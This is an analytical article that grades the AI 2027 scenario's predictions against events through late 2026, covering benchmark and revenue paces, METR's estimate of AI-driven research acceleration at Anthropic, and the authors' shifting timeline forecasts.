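AI Futures Project itself called the prediction about written rules an easy one. Of the scenario's riskier predictions, the one about coding agents was the most successful. In September 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualised revenue of more than $500 million, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. The scenario also predicted that people would give such agents instructions through Slack or Teams, which mostly didn't happen.

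The possible counterexample to the prediction about incidents occurred in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the scenario excluded cases in which users encourage the behaviour, and user encouragement only partly explains this case.

Of the four riskier predictions in the table, one was right, one was wrong, and graders could reasonably disagree about the other two. This record is much weaker than "most are on pace" suggests, but four predictions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill with much confidence.

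Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog disputed several grades. One objected that the bioweapons grade relied on precautionary safety ratings. Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for stricter safeguards, and OpenAI had said it expected future models to reach its "high" level. The studies behind the ratings mostly tested help for novices, and there was much less evidence that AI helps novices with laboratory work or helps experts past the hardest steps. The objection is a good one, because a company that tightens its safeguards as a precaution hasn't shown that its model gives substantial help.

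Another reader asked how the predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct if no such system existed. On the April graph, Agent-1 seemed to need an 80% time horizon of between 40 and 167 hours. METR's estimate for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was 66 minutes. The grading gives separate credit for each of Agent-1's traits, such as skill at hacking, even though no existing system was close to matching Agent-1 as a whole.

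A third reader doubted that any company was in the lead, since each was ahead in different areas, and asked which one the grading meant. The reader also took "frequently updated" to mean that models would be retrained daily or weekly, and thought that prediction deserved only a B. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario puts continual learning in early 2027. Finally, the reader noted that the public seemed to get new models within about a month, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain uses Agent-1 internally for much longer. Lifland or Kokotajlo agreed and said that leaving this out of the grading was an oversight.

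### One month behind

*Checking in on AI-2027*, the outside assessment from October 2025, had judged the scenario more favorably than the February grading did. It found that the scenario's predictions for August had come true in September, which put reality weeks rather than months behind schedule.

The scenario predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% on 29 September, and an agent built on GPT-5 scored 70% on 3 October. The prediction was for the original version of the test, but both scores were on its replacement. For SWE-bench Verified, the review counted the 82% that Sonnet 4.5 reached using several attempts.

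A one-month delay matters more when the forecast covers a shorter period. Lifland had explained in July, in a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, that "mid-2025" meant the end of August, although he accepted that the middle of the period was also a natural reading. The end of August was five months after the scenario's publication, and the OSWorld score took six months, so progress was 0.83 times as fast as predicted. If "mid-2025" means the start of July, the forecast covered three months and progress was 0.5 times as fast as predicted.

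A commenter on the October review calculated that the best SWE-bench Verified score with several attempts had risen by 2 points a month, not the 3 that the forecast required. Since May it had risen by only 1.8 points in four months, and the commenter warned that at that slower rate it would take almost seven more months to reach 85%. Claude Mythos Preview passed 85% in April 2026, close to the extrapolated date, but in one large jump rather than a slow climb.

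Others questioned how much a good result for 2025 could show. One commenter thought even a hardened sceptic of AI 2027 would probably have predicted these numbers almost as well, because the forecasts were only a few months ahead and nobody had considered them radical. Another, a self-described sceptic, said his expectations differed from the scenario's only from the start of 2027, when AI in the scenario starts to do research with little human help.

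AI 2027 makes a similar distinction. It describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as largely an extension of straight lines, and the part after that as much less predictable. It says the events of 2027 could happen up to about five times slower or faster.

### Stretching the scenario to fit

AI Futures Project uses the pace to calculate new dates for the rest of the story. AI Futures Project spelled out the formula in August 2026:

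new date = start + (scenario date − start)/pace

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, counting from April 2025 (2025.25), the beginning of 2027 becomes 2025.25 + 1.75/0.65 = 2027.94, or December 2027. The other averages in the grading give different dates.

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
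| 0.58 | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Choosing how to average therefore moves the first date by 11 months and the second by 17.

The formula assumes that the pace will stay the same, but AI Futures Project expects companies' computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. After adjusting for that, it gets a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead of late 2027 to mid-2029.

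SWE-bench Verified is a small test of the assumption. In the scenario, reaching 85% takes five months. At 0.19 times the scenario's pace, it would have taken 26 months, until June 2027, and at the overall pace of 0.65, less than eight months, until November 2025. It actually took 12 months. Neither pace predicted the date well, because the best score rises in jumps and the grading happened to come before a large one.

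Graders' estimates of the overall pace have also been unstable. The table shows the results of applying the formula to four of these estimates, using the milestone that the scenario places at the start of 2027.

| Assessment | Pace | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, July 2025 | 0.50 | October 2028 |
| *Checking in on AI-2027*, October 2025 | 0.80 | June 2027 |
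| AI Futures Project, February 2026 | 0.65 | December 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | 0.75 | August 2027 |

The implied date moved forward by 16 months between July and October 2025, mostly because Anthropic and a few other developers released better agents. The July assessment had warned that a one-month delay in a model's release could completely change the results.

Using a single pace also assumes that every part of the scenario slows by the same factor. A slow rise in benchmark scores in 2025 is weak evidence of how long AI would take to get from automated coding to superintelligence, which depends on how much AI speeds up research by then and how quickly research gets harder. At a pace of 0.65, the scenario's one year for that step becomes about 18 months only because SWE-bench scores, valuations and other measures were behind schedule in 2025. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's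 median for the step was still about one year, and Lifland's was about two. Their medians for the automation of coding were 2029 and the early 2030s, respectively, both later than in the slowed scenario.

Whether a pace of 0.65 should move a forecaster's dates earlier or later depends on why their median was later than the scenario's date. Lifland's median for the Superhuman Coder was 2030, while the scenario put it in March 2027. If he expected progress to be uniformly slower than in the scenario, his median implied a pace of about 0.37 in 2025, and 0.65 would be a reason to expect the milestone sooner. If he expected the early years to go roughly as written and obstacles to appear afterward, 0.65 would be a reason to expect the milestone later. He and Kokotajlo moved their dates later over the course of 2025.

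## Grading the AI 2027 predictions for 2026

AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026. It found that progress had run at 70–90% of the predicted pace, depending on which quantities it counted and how it averaged them. It used 75% to work out new dates. Its headline figure in February had been 65%.

### How much of the rise came from events

The two figures cover different predictions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, AI Futures Project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. It also skipped the prediction about the computing budget of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, because it lacked data. It estimated AI R&D uplift separately for public models and companies' internal models, whereas in February it had used one number for both.

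The February grades allow a rough check of how much these changes matter. Suppose the overall score is the average of five equally weighted categories: benchmarks (0.19), time horizon (0.66 or 1.04, depending on the curve), revenue and valuation (0.80), uplift (0.17) and computing power. If computing power scored about 1.1, the average would match the published range of 58–66%.

| Set of predictions | Lower time-horizon grade | Higher time-horizon grade |
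|---|---|---|
| February grades | 58% | 66% |
| Without benchmarks | 68% | 78% |
| Without benchmarks and computing power | 54% | 67% |
| All five, with two grades updated | 69% | 76% |

The last row uses later data. The best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85% after 12 months instead of the predicted five, a pace of 0.42. Lifland said in the spring that valuations were by then about on trend and revenue was further ahead than before, which raises that category to at least 1.08.

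Dropping the benchmark prediction adds 10 to 12 points without any new event, but dropping computing power removes most of that gain. Updating the old set of predictions also adds about 10 points, so the rise from 65% to 75% is probably real. Splitting the uplift estimate in two could have moved the result either way. Internal models are stronger, so their uplift is probably higher than the old single estimate, but uplift is a slow quantity and now counts twice in any average over individual predictions. AI Futures Project could have removed the doubt by also publishing new grades for the old set.

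### Hits and misses

| Prediction for 2026 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates much of coding early in the year | Coding agents spread very quickly | Right |
| Leading company's annualised revenue is $38 billion in September | About $65 billion (Anthropic) | Much too low |
| Leading company is worth $1 trillion in April | Close to that, by Lifland's estimate | About right |
| Best Chinese models are about six months behind | About four months on Epoch AI's index | About right |
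| China merges its AI projects and puts computing power first | No sign of it by August | Wrong |
| OpenBrain can keep out crime syndicates and disloyal staff | Anthropic and OpenAI can't yet | Wrong |
| More people name AI as a concern in a survey | No rise | Wrong |

AI Futures Project judged the scenario's chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. One sign is that Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release.

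The revenue figures come from Todd, who considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Counting from the scenario's $18 billion for the end of 2025, the logarithm of revenue grew 1.7 times as fast as predicted. The comparison switches from OpenAI, which had the highest revenue at the end of 2025, to Anthropic, which had overtaken it by September, so growth at any single company may have been slower or faster. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

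The prediction about Chinese models may be more accurate than its grade suggests. A four-month gap would mean that a Chinese company had a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview by August, which AI Futures Project doubts. If that doubt is right, the gap is longer than four months and closer to the predicted six.

AI Futures Project says its prediction about public concern was its biggest error. It suspects that it chose a poor measure, because AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier even though the survey shows no change. People who answered AI Digest's survey made a similar mistake about Gallup's question, so it was already clear by the end of 2025 that survey answers are hard to predict from public attention. A better measure would help with the next forecast, but this prediction should still be recorded as a miss.

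### Predictions that fall due at the end of the year

All the gradings discussed here were published before the predictions in the scenario's late-2026 chapter fell due, but some of those predictions can already be checked. The scenario's leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026, a level Anthropic had passed by September. In the scenario, the Defense Department starts to hire OpenBrain in late 2026, whereas Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). The scenario doesn't include the dispute that followed. In February 2026 the defense secretary designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a federal judge blocked the designation. OpenAI accepted the terms and expanded its own contract.

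The scenario also predicts that the leading company will be worth $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion by the end of the year. A company valued at about $1 trillion in April would have to reach at least two and a half times that value in eight months. The predicted 30% rise in US stocks is for the whole of 2026, so it can't be graded until the last day of trading. The scenario gives no source for the size of the predicted 10,000-person protest in Washington, so a grader will have to choose one.

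### METR's estimate of the speed-up

AI R&D uplift had the lowest grade in February, when it was about eight months behind the scenario. In November, AI Futures Project judged AI's contribution to progress to be five months ahead of the scenario, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

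The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace after October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

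METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. All the figures describe well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the findings may not carry over to more complex work.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed this evidence to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

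One rival explanation is that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. In the spring, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview was only one data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Anthropic removed the details. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that someone looking only at public models can still argue for a single jump. The unreleased models in METR's data rule that out, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

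A jump followed by a faster pace remains possible. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* with a step up at Mythos Preview and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the later models well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later gives 1.69. Both figures are inside METR's interval, so a jump would reduce the acceleration but not eliminate it. dprkay also warns that the error bars are large enough that the pattern could be noise.

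The speed-up is more certain than how much of it comes from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. A third researcher favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic removed that cause from the text. Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April 2026 and attributed it to reasoning models.

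Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The agreement between the two organisations is only modest support, because both relied on Anthropic's data.

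### From METR's estimate to a five-month lead

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's report that overall progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If progress is 1.9 times the old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the result is 1.72, which matches their figure. With METR's estimate for all developers, 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.3. If AI accounts for only half of the extra 0.9, the result is 1.45.

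The 1.7 can't be compared directly with the scenario's uplift, which speeds up only algorithmic progress. If algorithms account for half of all progress, as in the April 2025 model, 1.7 overall corresponds to an uplift of 2.4. The scenario has an uplift of 1.5 in early 2026 and 4 in March 2027. A smooth curve between them passes 2.4 in August or September 2026, which would put reality slightly behind the scenario in November. If algorithms account for only 30%, the uplift is 3.3 and reality is two or three months ahead. This conversion is crude because the scenario's uplift rises in steps as new agents arrive, but it shows that the five-month lead is less certain than the acceleration.

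A speed-up in overall progress also implies a much larger speed-up for the people doing the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works through this reasoning step by step for a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Computing power grows at its old rate, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast.
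2. New algorithms need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speed-up is higher still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is consistent with Cotra's figure. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up in coding was 2, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, which would have given about 2.5 by November. That is a quarter of Cotra's figure, but it should have been higher than hers because coding is easier to automate than the rest of research. Either Kokotajlo's estimate was far too low, or METR's estimate of the acceleration is too high.

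### The November forecasts

Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model was the most aggressive of the authors' three versions. Less than three months before the update, even that version gave a chance of under 4% that the speed-up would be 1.7 or more by November 2026.

Such a surprise can mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose the true chance was 4%, and that an assessment like METR's would report 1.7 or more in 60% of the cases where the speed-up is that large and in 10% of the cases where it isn't. After the report, the chance that the speed-up is real would be 0.024/(0.024 + 0.096), or 20%. It would exceed 50% only if the false-alarm rate were below 2.5%. Anyone who believes the report on METR's evidence therefore also has to believe that the model's 4% was far too low. Lifland and colleagues accept this and looked for the model's mistake, but their analysis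 was preliminary and reached no firm conclusion.

Their new forecasts are for the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. They estimated this date in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
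| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

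All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on data from Anthropic over the same months. The earliest date also depends on the speed-up assumed for May 2026. The model's dates became later when Lifland and colleagues added the requirement that this speed-up be only 1.2.

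Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks much of the change corrects an earlier failure to believe what the companies had been saying. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card six weeks before METR's report.

### The authors' revisions

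A forecaster's changes of mind are a record too. The table gives median dates, except in the last row.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | About January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
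| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The authors moved the dates later during 2025, when they built a better model and progress was slightly slower than they had expected. They moved the dates earlier three times in 2026.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the first of these moves. Largely because METR had published version 1.1 of its time horizons and tested newer models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, a judgement based on how much one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If the 80% horizon grows from that model's 70 minutes with a constant doubling time, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time brings a three-year horizon forward by about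 18 months, and the lower requirement saves another six.

In August the authors added two methods that don't rely on time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates the speed-up in coding. With Kokotajlo's numbers, the speed-up has to rise from 2 to 20. The part above 1 doubles every five months, so it needs 4.2 doublings to grow from 1 to 19, which gives a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo was struck by how similar the full model's results were with all three methods. But he had chosen the inputs to all of them, and the authors concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple coding model before he chose his own inputs.

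In August, the authors also began forecasting what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically possible. Before that, they had never agreed on whether to allow for governments or companies slowing it down. This change can only make a date earlier, so it may explain part of Kokotajlo's shift from mid-2028 to November 2027.

The forecasts changed most in November. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. In November, he considered a harder milestone likely in 2027. Kokotajlo's forecast changed less because his August median for the Automated Coder was already in 2027, though he had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

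Frequent revision can be reasonable. If a forecaster uses all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision, and one revision to a later date followed by three to earlier dates is consistent with that. The size of the revisions is more worrying. Kokotajlo's AGI median went from 2028 to the end of 2030 in nine months, and the November forecasts imply a date close to the original one. Either the evidence from 2025 was misleading about the trend, or the forecasters give too much weight to the newest evidence. A decision based on their median in January 2026 would have assumed about three more years until AGI than one based on the median in November.

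FutureSearch has revised its forecast much less. In April 2026 it moved its median for the Superhuman Coder from 2032 to 2031. If coding is fully automated in 2027 or 2028, FutureSearch will have updated too slowly.

### Why outside graders disagree

A consultant in Hamburg runs an independent tracker of 53 predictions from the scenario. In spring 2026 he counted 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 were "emerging" and 9 weren't testable yet. He reports that 27 of the 53, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the 22 that were "emerging" or not yet testable raises the share to 27 of 31, or 87%.

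He also thinks risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. He writes that most capability predictions were late, while several about security and government came early. His main example is Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws. But finding flaws is itself a capability, so the pattern depends partly on which predictions he counts as risks. He marked only four predictions as behind, so many of the late ones must have a different status.

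FutureSearch's review matches Mythos Preview with a passage in the chapter for late 2025, where Agent-1's training in coding also makes it a good hacker. The tracker instead matches it with Agent-2, which appears in early 2027. Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026, so it was several months late by FutureSearch's reading and most of a year early by the tracker's.

The FutureSearch review is an essay that draws parallels between the scenario and real events, and its author admits that he can't measure how many details were right. Some of the parallels are loose. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps a model internal in January 2027 and only a small elite knows about it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, but it announced the model publicly and described its abilities. FutureSearch also compares the Pentagon's dispute with a whole company to a part of the scenario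 in which individuals sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions in May 2027. Readers looking for resemblances in a long story will find some even if the forecast had no merit, so a fair count would also include events that the scenario should have contained but didn't.

Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, judged the predictions less favorably because he gave most weight to uplift, which was graded at 17% at the time. That grade would have been very different by November, so his verdict looks dated, but the change supports his choice of measure.

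These graders agree about most of the facts but disagree about which predictions to count, which real events match which passages, and whether a prediction that is still open should count for or against the scenario.

### Whether early accuracy supports the later claims

The scenario's most important claims are about 2027 and after. Its accuracy so far supports those claims only to the extent that people with other views would have predicted the same events differently.

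Newman argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slow, complicated change don't disagree much about what happens before AI is stronger than any human expert. Lifland objected that if this were literally true, no evidence could separate the two views until then. Newman then softened his wording.

As a hypothetical example, a reader who gives the explosive view a 20% chance should raise it to 27% if the benchmark and revenue results of 2025 and 2026 were one and a half times as likely under that view as under the gradual view. If METR's finding was also four times as likely under the explosive view, the probability rises to 60%. Using a ratio of two instead, because such reports can be wrong, gives 43%. Most of the increase comes from the evidence about AI speeding up research, although that evidence is the least certain.

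This is the best argument for taking the later chapters more seriously than in 2025. The scenario's weakest step was the one from good benchmark scores to faster research, and a careful outside assessment now suggests that it is happening. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Computing power and coding agents arrived roughly when the scenario required them, so the sequence of events leading into 2027 is still intact.

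However, a speed-up of 1.7 is far below the uplift of 50 that the scenario reaches later in 2027. As Cotra points out, each new idea takes more work to find than the last, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. The data so far can't show whether AI's help will grow faster than that. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, whereas taking over research requires judgement about which questions to pursue.

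The scenario's political predictions have done worse than its technical ones, so a reader could accept its pace of AI progress and still reject its account of how governments respond. Competition with China drives many of the scenario's later decisions, but the Chinese effort to merge AI projects hadn't begun by August. FutureSearch took China's absence as a reason to expect it to matter less. The missed predictions on security are a reason to expect it to matter more, because weakly protected models are easier to steal.

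The record gives even less support to claims about what superhuman AI would want or do. Revenue, time horizons and coding scores depend on how capable AI is, and a very capable system could be either safe or dangerous. Testing those claims requires experiments on how AI systems behave, however accurate a scenario's dates are.
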